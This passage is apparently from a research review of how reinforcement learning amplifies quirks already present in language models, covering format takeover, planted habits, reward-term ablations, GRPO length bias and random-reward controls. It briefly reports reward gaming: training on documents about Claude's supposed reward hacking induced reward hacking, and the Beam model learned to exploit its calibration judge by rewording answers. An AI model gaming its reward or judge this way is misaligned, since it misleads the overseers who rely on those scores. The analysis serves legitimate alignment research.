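The most accurate format usually took over, but the most common one didn't always do so. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training data, the small model began by using that format for 62% of its solutions and TinyGSM's for 28%, yet TinyGSM's took over. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format took over and the model ended up less accurate. The same formats took over under GRPO as under PPO, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the larger model trained on all three sets, prose took over despite having the lowest starting share. Results from a small model therefore don't reliably predict which format a larger one will amplify, even with identical data and rewards.

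These models lost part of what they had learned in pretraining. In the small model trained on all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly late in training. Probabilities add up to 1, so amplifying one format has to suppress the others. General erosion would also affect text unrelated to maths, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

Another of their results looks much more like a quirk. They pretrained a small model only on TinyGSM, where each function begins with a description in quotation marks. Python accepts single or double marks, and the starting model used both. Reinforcement learning made it settle on one kind, although the choice can't affect the answer. Perhaps solutions with that kind happened to be correct more often, so the reward favoured it as a side effect.

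A little exposure to a context in pretraining can be enough for a model to learn harder problems in that context through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, gave 100-million-parameter models synthetic maths problems set in different contexts, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They varied the share of pretraining data that used one context, always in its simplest problems, and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The models failed to learn harder problems in that context when the share was 0% or 0.1%, but at 1% they learned even problems with ten times as many operations.

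### Reasoning habits in Qwen and Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran identical PPO training on two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

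The researchers suspected that four reasoning habits explained the gap: checking results, backtracking after a mistake, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model showed all four more often than Llama did. To test whether the habits were the cause, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to demonstrate them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, so the examples can't have helped by supplying correct answers. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left Llama's accuracy at 30–35%.

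Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. One version used documents rich in the four habits, and a control used documents with few of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Only the version with habit-rich text caught up with Qwen, so neither the format nor the rewriting model's style explains the improvement.

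Whether a planted habit survived also depended on which other habits the model had. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced subgoals and working backwards. Subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the examples paired them with backtracking alone. So a quirk disappearing in one run is weak evidence that the reward selects against it, because the same reward might preserve it in a model with different alternatives.

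### Planting and suppressing a film quote

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) used a more artificial task that allows exact measurement. Models were rewarded for producing the line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. A response without the full quote received no reward, and extra text around the quote reduced the reward.

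Before reinforcement learning, the team made two altered copies of each model. They trained one copy to produce the quote by fine-tuning it on film quotes, with the target quote making up 20% of the examples. For the other copy, they reversed the training objective on the quote to make it less likely. The table shows the share of 10,000 responses that contained the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

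| Model | Planted (%) | Unmodified (%) | Suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |

Training directly rewarded the quote, which explains why it spread at all, but how far it spread depended largely on how often the model produced it at the start. In Qwen2-1.5B, the odds of producing the quote rose about 140-fold when training started from the model with the quote planted, but only 2.3-fold from the unmodified model, which had probably sampled too few successes to learn from. Unmodified Qwen2-7B did learn the quote almost perfectly, though only after about 40 steps without visible progress.

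Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, presumably because it fell so far short of 100%. The standard for a quirk would be different, since a phrase that went from 0.5% to 10% of responses would be a conspicuous new habit.

The suppressed copies need one more control, a copy with a different quote suppressed. Training a model to avoid a sentence may damage it more broadly, and that damage could also stop it from learning the quote. The control would show whether that happened.

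### A finer-grained reward

The same paper shows that the outcome can also depend on the reward when the starting model is fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a particular AIME problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training on that problem raised this to 10.2% with a pass-or-fail reward and to 92.2% with partial credit. For partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checked for five steps of the solution, which earned between 0.05 and 0.25 each and 0.6 in total, while a correct final answer earned 1.

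The results from Clay and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. The starting model had already solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts, often enough for a pass@k test to detect. The suppressed copy, which started at zero, never reached the correct answer of 117 under either reward. Partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, the amount given for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for the near miss of 118. Partial credit for text resembling the film quote brought the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the pass-or-fail reward, but left Qwen3-8B at zero.

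So a finer-grained reward can amplify a rare tendency much more than a coarser one. Chat judges also give graded scores, so they may amplify rare stylistic habits that a pass-or-fail check would not.

### A threshold of successful groups

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured when the reward overcomes the prior. They wrote a game in which a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but 5% of chests open only with the hammer. The probability that a chest is one of these is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The hammer becomes the better choice above 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

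The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player who switched with those probabilities. The models learned to do almost the same, switching 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO with a reward for escaping changed these figures to 10% and 77%. It made the models switch more where switching helped and less where it didn't, so it didn't simply strengthen the more familiar action.

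The results changed when switching was rare in the pretraining games. When those games switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. The reward did not discourage switching at that point in the game, but the key kept earning rewards and displaced a better, rarer action. Here the reward itself eroded part of the prior, so a loss of rare behaviour doesn't rule out the reward as its cause.

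A model learns nothing from a GRPO group whose attempts all earn the same reward, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability q, the formula behind pass@k gives the chance that a group of N attempts includes at least one success as 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. They added up these chances over all the groups. A run had about a 10% chance of learning to switch when the expected number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

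Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, 5% of the chests need the hammer, and q is 2% for those chests. Groups of 4 would give about 99 groups with at least one success, but groups of 256 only about 20, because several successes in one group count once. In the actual experiment, which used the more frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned it, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256 did.

The game had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for either none of the rules (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A quirk might spread in the same way to contexts where training never sampled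 it, much as goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

The threshold also depends on how long training lasts. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, compared with a predicted 15.1. A habit that never appears in a short academic run could therefore appear in a longer industrial one.

These results all come from a synthetic world with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, models of at most 85 million parameters and variants of a single algorithm. The figure of 35 is specific to that setting, and lower learning rates raised it two- or threefold. The team also tried the game on Olmo 3 7B, but the final model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands. They therefore couldn't run reinforcement learning on it.

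### Habits that the reward ignores

When a model is trained on a skill, the reward reinforces successful attempts, and the starting model determines whether there are enough of them to reinforce. Many quirks don't affect the reward. Counting successful groups is of little use for studying these quirks, because a neutral phrase appears in both successful and unsuccessful attempts.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a July 2026 post from an AI alignment research group, suggests how such a quirk might grow anyway. Imagine a coding model with three possible actions: solving the task while calling bugs "goblins", solving it without the word, and failing. Both solutions earn 1 and failure earns 0. The update to each action's score is proportional to

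pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. The two solutions have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, so its lead grows. If the actions start at 20%, 10% and 70%, the ratio between the two solutions grows from 2:1 to about 5:1 by the time 90% of attempts succeed, and to 14:1 at 99%. With small batches, chance matters too, and simulated runs that started with equal probabilities ended with different winners.

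Goblin mentions become more frequent in this example because failed attempts never contain them, so mentioning goblins is correlated with success. If failures mentioned goblins just as often, and the network could learn the word and the solution separately, the expected rate wouldn't change. Testing whether a quirk is neutral therefore requires comparing the average reward of responses with and without it, including failures.

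A planted tendency can also fade with further training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in its reward. The documents contained no demonstrations, but training on them could still raise or lower how often the models did this. In a comment on these preliminary results, Hu noted that later SFT or reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour in Haiku, a small Claude model. Hu took this as support for the idea that starting conditions matter less than long-run incentives, especially in less capable models.

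Geodesic stresses that its toy models prove nothing about real language models, and proposes a direct test. Researchers would use SFT to give copies of a model a harmless habit, such as calling bugs goblins, at several starting rates, then run the same reinforcement learning on each copy. If the reward favours the habit, its odds should rise from every starting rate. If the reward is neutral, the average rate should stay about the same while the rates in individual runs drift up or down. If general erosion produces the habit, a copy that was never trained to have it should also develop it, along with unrelated quirks, as that copy drifts from its base model.

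## Changing reward terms while the starting model stays fixed

The most direct test for a reward artifact is to train several copies of one checkpoint, change a single term of the reward or the loss in each, and see whether the quirk still grows. If it grows just as much in every copy, erosion becomes more plausible. If it stops growing when one term is removed, that term was necessary for the growth, at least in this setting.

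Everything except the reward terms has to stay the same. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward's effect is hard to separate from those of the algorithm, the data and the sampling method.

### Designing the comparison

The researcher first lists every term, including those outside the written reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, had two equally weighted reward terms, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning inside set tags. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a weak KL penalty, a rule limiting the size of updates, and a maximum response length. The length limit acts much like a reward term, because a response cut off before its answer can't be marked correct.

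DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and response length jumped. Use of the word "wait" also spiked after about step 8,000. The paper presents this as a form of reflection that the model learned at a particular stage of training, but the new limit is an obvious alternative explanation. Continuing to train a second copy of the model under the old limit would test that explanation.

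Some terms appear only in the code. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, a step that is not in PPO's formula. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

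Removing a term is usually more informative than shrinking it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for avoiding bullet points. If all four responses in a group are correct and two avoid bullet points, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are ±1, as large as if the responses had differed in correctness. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 would still give ±1, whereas removing it would leave this group with no effect. A minor term can therefore gain influence late in training, when more groups are entirely correct.

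Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds. The confidence intervals in the *Beam Model Technical Report* come from resampling the evaluation tasks, and the report warns that they don't include variation between training runs. If the prevalence of a quirk varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of s, detecting a difference of d takes roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

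runs of each version. With s at 3 percentage points, a difference of 5 points takes about six runs. A difference of 10 points takes fewer than two by this formula, but it is too optimistic for such small numbers, so three is a sensible minimum. This is affordable for small models. One 7-billion-parameter training run by Liu and colleagues took 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so twelve such runs would take about 2,600 GPU-hours.

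The researcher should compare the versions both after the same number of steps and at the same task score, because removing a reward term often changes how quickly the model learns. If the quirk is rarer at equal steps but equally common at equal scores, removing the term may only have slowed training. The researcher should choose which score to match in advance, since two models can match on pass@1 and differ on pass@64. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about coverage, and warns against quietly switching between them to make a result look better. A third comparison, at equal drift from the base model on unrelated text, tests for erosion.

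### How a reward favours a quirk it doesn't mention

A reward can favour a quirk that none of its terms refers to, as with the double-check phrase in correct answers. To find which terms favour the quirk, a researcher can score the starting model's responses with each term separately and compare the scores of responses with and without it.

The lengths of correct and incorrect answers have to be compared within each prompt, because GRPO's advantage reflects only differences between answers to the same prompt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, R1-Zero's incorrect answers to maths questions averaged 8,206 characters and its correct answers 4,965. Hard questions probably lead to answers that are both longer and more often wrong, so pooling all the questions would probably overstate how strongly the reward favours short answers.

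Judges often introduce unintended preferences. The reward model that scored Beam's conversations gave longer responses higher scores, so the developers subtracted a length penalty. Another of Beam's rewards, meant to encourage calibrated answers, had five levels, with confident correct answers at the top, confident wrong ones at the bottom, and hedged answers and refusals to guess in between. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this by changing how it phrased its answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team replaced the five levels with three, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one.

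### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, although neither of its reward terms concerned language. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's multilingual training data, which included especially large amounts of English and Chinese. This explains why the model could mix languages, but not why it did so more often as training progressed.

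When training the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

The team added a new term directly to the other rewards, equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the right language. A 200-word chain with 30 words in the wrong language would earn 0.85. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without this term. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without it but stayed stable with it. Adding the term left maths performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse.

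This ablation used a distilled model that had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning data, whereas R1-Zero had no SFT. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's distilled models mixed languages more than the models they were built from when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. So the language mixing in the ablation may have come from the SFT data. The same paper found that language mixing persisted in DeepSeek-R1 despite the consistency reward.

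The result also does not show what originally caused the language mixing. A penalty can suppress a habit regardless of its cause, so the ablation shows that language mixing responds to reward, but not that the accuracy reward had favoured it. The erosion hypothesis also predicts a gradual loss of consistency.

*Think Natively* (2025) provides better evidence that an accuracy reward can favour a language. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Without the consistency reward, the model was more accurate and answered every question in English. Presumably the model solved problems best in English, so rewarding accuracy indirectly favoured English. General erosion wouldn't be expected to produce such a consistent change along with higher accuracy. But answering entirely in English differs from mixing languages within one response, so this is only indirect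 evidence about R1-Zero.

Mixing languages may also help. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters significantly improved performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The slight loss in coding performance after DeepSeek added its consistency reward fits this, but any extra reward term might dilute the accuracy signal. A control run could test for this by adding an irrelevant term of similar size. A more direct test of whether mixing helps would be to sample many answers to the same question from DeepSeek's V3 base model and check whether the mixed ones are correct more often.

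### Length normalisation in GRPO

The division by length is a loss term that can produce a quirk even when the reward has no preference about length. In GRPO's original loss, the weight on each token of a response is

A / |o|

where A is the response's advantage and |o| is its number of tokens. Suppose a model is partway through a failing solution. It can give up and answer, for a total of 100 tokens, or write "Wait" and continue to 400 tokens, and the answer will be wrong either way. Let p be the probability of continuing and −a the advantage of a wrong answer. At the token where the two paths separate, the expected push on the log-odds of continuing is proportional to

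a × p(1 − p) × (1/100 − 1/400)

This is positive, so the model becomes more likely to continue. Training discourages both choices, but the short one four times as strongly. If the answer will be right either way, the advantage is positive, so the sign reverses and the model becomes more likely to stop early. Dividing every response by the same constant would make the last bracket zero.

Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the pushes from right and wrong answers would cancel on average if length were unrelated to correctness. They needn't cancel once the model's work so far indicates that an attempt is failing, because most attempts that reach such a point have negative advantages. Wrong answers could then grow longer while right ones got shorter.

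Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with each version, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Under both, responses grew longer at first as rewards rose. Once improvement slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model that had received extra pretraining on maths showed a similar difference in length.

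Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The second division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which may also affect response length. Testing two more versions, each with only one division removed, would separate their effects. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some independent support, since a simpler form of fine-tuning produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than with correct ones alone.

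Other researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect isn't very significant in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probabilities of whole responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO, though harder questions could again explain part of that gap. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends when an experiment was repeated with the corrected loss, so a change that matters for a quirk may hardly affect benchmark scores.

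The measurements of R1-Zero suggest that the bias wasn't the main reason for its long answers.

| Average length (characters) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, but both grew about eightfold. The comparison isn't perfect, because R1-Zero answered many more questions correctly, and the questions it still got wrong were probably harder. The version of GRPO given in *DeepSeek-R1* also has no explicit division by length, so outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero had this bias without seeing the training code.

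Replacing the division can introduce a different imbalance. The table compares a 100-token correct response with a 400-token incorrect one, assuming their advantages are equal and opposite.

| Loss divided by | Weight per token, correct : incorrect | Total weight, correct : incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's length (GRPO) | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO, a later variant) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
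| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 |

*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that the first two options both have flaws. Dividing by all the tokens lets the longer side dominate the update, while dividing by each response's length ignores how many tokens a response contains. Switching between them in an experiment therefore replaces one possible influence on length with another.

### Self-reflection and prompt templates

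Liu and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning had created R1-Zero's self-reflection. They gave six base models 500 maths questions and searched the responses for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives, and they counted a response only if GPT-4o-mini also judged it to contain self-reflection. Nearly all the base models reflected sometimes, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Different model families favoured different phrases, which the researchers attribute to their pretraining data.

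Reinforcement learning amplified a habit that the base model already had. DeepSeek reports that the count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training. If that count is per response, it rose no faster than answer length, so the rate per thousand words may not have risen. The word list also included "but" and "however", which are common in any long text.

Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection to the same question. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Estimating a reward advantage requires this within-prompt comparison, but they made it on the finished model. Reflection may have helped more earlier in training, so repeating the comparison on the base model and intermediate checkpoints would give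 better evidence of why reflection grew.

The prompt template can distort such comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five maths benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare question, 24.2% with Qwen's own template and 7.9% with the template used to train R1-Zero. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% in all three cases. The apparent gain therefore ranged from about 7 to 32 points, and much of the largest gain only reversed the drop caused by the template. The template can also make a quirk appear to change. Every version in an ablation should use the same template, and the researcher should measure the starting model's quirk under several templates.

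### Beam's unnecessary follow-up questions

Beam's developers trained one of its two teacher models on tasks in which it helped a simulated user, for example as a customer-service agent. The simulated user often held back details, so the model had to ask for them. After this training, the model also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two graders that the team added to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalized unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalized withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. The team weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags agreed with human labels, then multiplied the original score by the resulting factors. The same factor therefore takes more off a higher score. For example, a factor of 0.5 would lower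 a score of 0.8 by 0.4, but a score of 0.2 by only 0.1.

The graders reduced the number of follow-up questions and clarifications, but the report doesn't give the size of the reduction. To curb the same habit, the team also cut off conversations in the SFT data at the first follow-up message that a judge considered unnecessary. Without a run that uses only the graders, it isn't clear how much each measure contributed.

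The graders don't identify the original cause, for the same reason that DeepSeek's language reward doesn't. The best evidence for the cause is that the habit appeared after training on the customer-service tasks. The team could have tested this by repeating the training without those tasks, or by keeping them and rewarding the model only for questions whose answers it needed. Like the goblin mentions, the habit spread to contexts where the suspected reward didn't apply, so a researcher who examined only the rewards in those contexts would have missed the likely cause.

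### Forecasting growth from the starting model

Beam's developers also tried to predict which behaviours would grow, using an equation inspired by population genetics. Let π be the prevalence of a behaviour. Let g be its reward advantage, the difference between the average rewards of responses with and without it, measured in standard deviations within a group. The equation is

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

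where L is the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a single constant for the speed of learning under a given recipe.

The formula follows from GRPO's advantages, which average zero within a group. Responses with the behaviour therefore have an average advantage of g(1 − π), and the others have −gπ. The push on each kind of response is proportional to how common it is and to its average advantage. The push on responses with the behaviour is κη × π × g(1 − π), and the push on the others is the same size with the opposite sign, so the difference between them contains a factor of 2.

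With equal g, a habit at 30% moves about eleven times as fast in log-odds as one at 2%:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.21 / 0.0196 ≈ 10.7

The difference is even greater in percentage points, about 115 times, because the same change in log-odds moves a rare habit's percentage less. Solving the equation over time shows that the rarer habit has reached only about 2.15% when the common one reaches 50%. The rarer habit takes about 16 times as long to reach 50%, and it spends roughly three-quarters of that time below 10%. A trait curve can therefore start with a long flat stretch even when the reward advantage is constant. This may explain the delay before Qwen2-7B began to learn the film quote in the experiment by Clay and colleagues.

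Beam's equation describes the course of a training run, in which rare behaviours receive fewer updates because the model seldom samples them. In the ideal solution under a KL penalty, by contrast, equal reward weights multiply the odds of rare and common habits by the same factor. When two starting models end with different rates, Beam's equation can help determine whether their different starting rates are enough to explain the gap.

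To make a forecast, the team measured π and g before reinforcement learning, using a few dozen groups of scored responses. They fitted κη once, on one completed run, and reused it for the others. A few dozen groups may be too few for a rare quirk. If a quirk appears in 2% of responses across 40 groups of 16, the estimate of g rests on about 13 examples and has a standard error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations, which could easily make the sign of g unclear. If the quirk appears in 30% of responses, the standard error is less than 0.1.

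### The test over 318 runs

The headline test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* concerns a related equation for the reward itself:

dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward and σ is its standard deviation within a group. The idea is that reward rises faster when responses to the same prompt still differ in quality, and levels off near the highest score the model can reach in k attempts. Over 318 post-training runs, the predicted gains in the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Using the pass@k ceiling alone gave 0.46. Squaring these figures, the forecast accounts for about 62% of the variation, compared with 21%.

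The 318 runs are good evidence that measurements of the starting model help predict reward gains, but weaker evidence about quirks, because they tested predictions of rewards, which training directly increases. The team says the first equation predicted whether each misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but gives no similar correlation. The runs also all came from one developer and probably shared much of their data and code, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

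The equation also assumes that g stays constant, but it may not. A judge may stop distinguishing between responses once nearly all of them are good, or a habit that once helped may become useless after the model learns a better one. Measuring g again at later checkpoints would show whether it has changed.

The forecast could still be very useful for testing the erosion hypothesis. When g is near zero, the equation predicts that a behaviour will stay at its SFT rate. If many unrelated quirks with no measurable reward advantage grow anyway, something other than direct reward is causing the growth, and erosion is one candidate. If quirks grow roughly as forecast, little of the growth is left for erosion to explain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that most alignment-relevant behaviours are already present after SFT, but reinforcement learning can change their rates dramatically.

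Outsiders can't repeat the 318 runs from Beam's released weights, because they would need the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the prompts and the graders. The finished model also reflects the merging of two teachers. But they could apply the equation to Olmo 3 without training anything. They would sample responses from the DPO checkpoint, score them with the published reward code and chat judge, and estimate π and g for perhaps twenty quirks. They could then fit the learning constant on a few quirks, forecast the rest, and compare the forecasts with the final model. Olmo 3's loss doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so they should measure g in raw reward points.

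### Rewards with wider effects

A reward can change behaviour that it doesn't score. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the helpfulness reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage. From the contest results alone, the decline would look like erosion. It was erosion in the sense that the model got worse at something unrelated to the reward, but it came from optimizing a particular flawed reward term.

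Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report that even harmless rewards can amplify broader misbehaviour. Clay and colleagues cite their work as an example of how reinforcement learning can produce unintuitive results in language models. The finding is a problem for any method that looks for a reward term favouring the misbehaviour. Every term might score the misbehaviour neutrally, so that g is about zero and the forecast is no growth, but training on the harmless reward could still increase it.

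An ablation would still detect the effect if removing the harmless reward stopped the misbehaviour from growing, but explaining it would be harder. The reward might strengthen a habit that the model associates with misbehaviour, or any training of that length might have done the same. An equal-drift comparison with a second harmless reward would help decide between these explanations.

Two terms can also hide each other's effects. In *Think Natively*, removing the language reward raised accuracy, but removing it along with another reward gave the worst overall performance of any version. Suppose a quirk appears at a rate of 20% under the full reward, 18% when either of two terms is removed, and 4% when both are removed. A researcher who removed only one term at a time might conclude that neither matters much and wrongly blame erosion for most of the quirk. When single removals have little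 effect, the next run should remove all the suspected terms together.

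## Training on random rewards as a control

Removing every suspected reward term still leaves any term that nobody suspected. A more thorough control keeps the rest of the training run unchanged but sets each response's reward to 1 or 0 by coin toss, regardless of content. Responses with a quirk then receive no more reward on average than responses without it. If the quirk still becomes more common in repeated runs, the cause must lie in the starting model, the prompts or the update rule, which turns rewards into changes in the model.

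*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for correct answers. An independent coin toss carries no information about which responses are correct, so changing the definition of "correct" would leave the training run unchanged. The same proof works with "mentions a goblin" in place of "correct". It requires that nothing else in training depends on the property. For example, if the code discards responses above a length limit, the control no longer holds for quirks that make responses longer.

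### How noise can favour likely responses

Advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so under random rewards the boosts and penalties for a common response cancel out on average, and training doesn't favor it just for being common. However, the clipping in the loss can upset this balance.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. Once those updates have moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, clipping stops the loss from pushing it further in the same direction. The upper limit restricts rare tokens but not very likely ones, as an example in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, while a token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible.

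The lower limit partly offsets this, because it stops the rare token's probability from falling below 1.6%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit increases entropy, the variety of a model's choices, while the upper limit decreases it.

Even without clipping, repeated sampling can also make an individual run settle on a response that was common at the start, especially if the run reuses a few prompts. With 16 responses per prompt, a response that the model gives 5% of the time appears in 56% of groups. If a few chance penalties cut its rate to 1%, it appears in only 15% of groups, so its rate has fewer chances to recover. A dominant response appears in nearly every group, so its rate can recover quickly after chance penalties.

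But random updates can also flatten a model's predictions. Suppose a token has a probability of 90%, and an update is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 1. Its probability becomes either 96.1% or 76.8%, which averages 86.4%. Large random changes therefore tend to make a confident model less confident, and clipping limits such changes.

### Qwen's habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 with a probability of one half. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the reward depended on correct answers. Rewarding it for matching a particular wrong answer added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

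The result closest to a quirk is a change in how often the model used Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65.0% of solutions included code, although the model couldn't run it and made up the outputs. Training on random rewards gradually raised that share to as much as 95.6%. Training on true rewards also raised it to about 90% at first, but the share then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary prose.

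Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from this habit. The untrained model got 60.9% of its code solutions right but only about a third of its other solutions. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. An SFT version of OLMo 2 already used code in 98% of its solutions, but these were less accurate than its prose solutions, so more code wouldn't have helped it.

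The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt, as it did when Liu and colleagues compared templates. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the improvement from standard prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

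### The case for and against clipping

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) identify three competing explanations for Qwen's gains: clipping, leaked test problems and model strength. They consider the question open.

To test the first explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the code in one, and in the other two they adjusted the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update and clipping never applied. Accuracy and the use of code both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably without it over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping.

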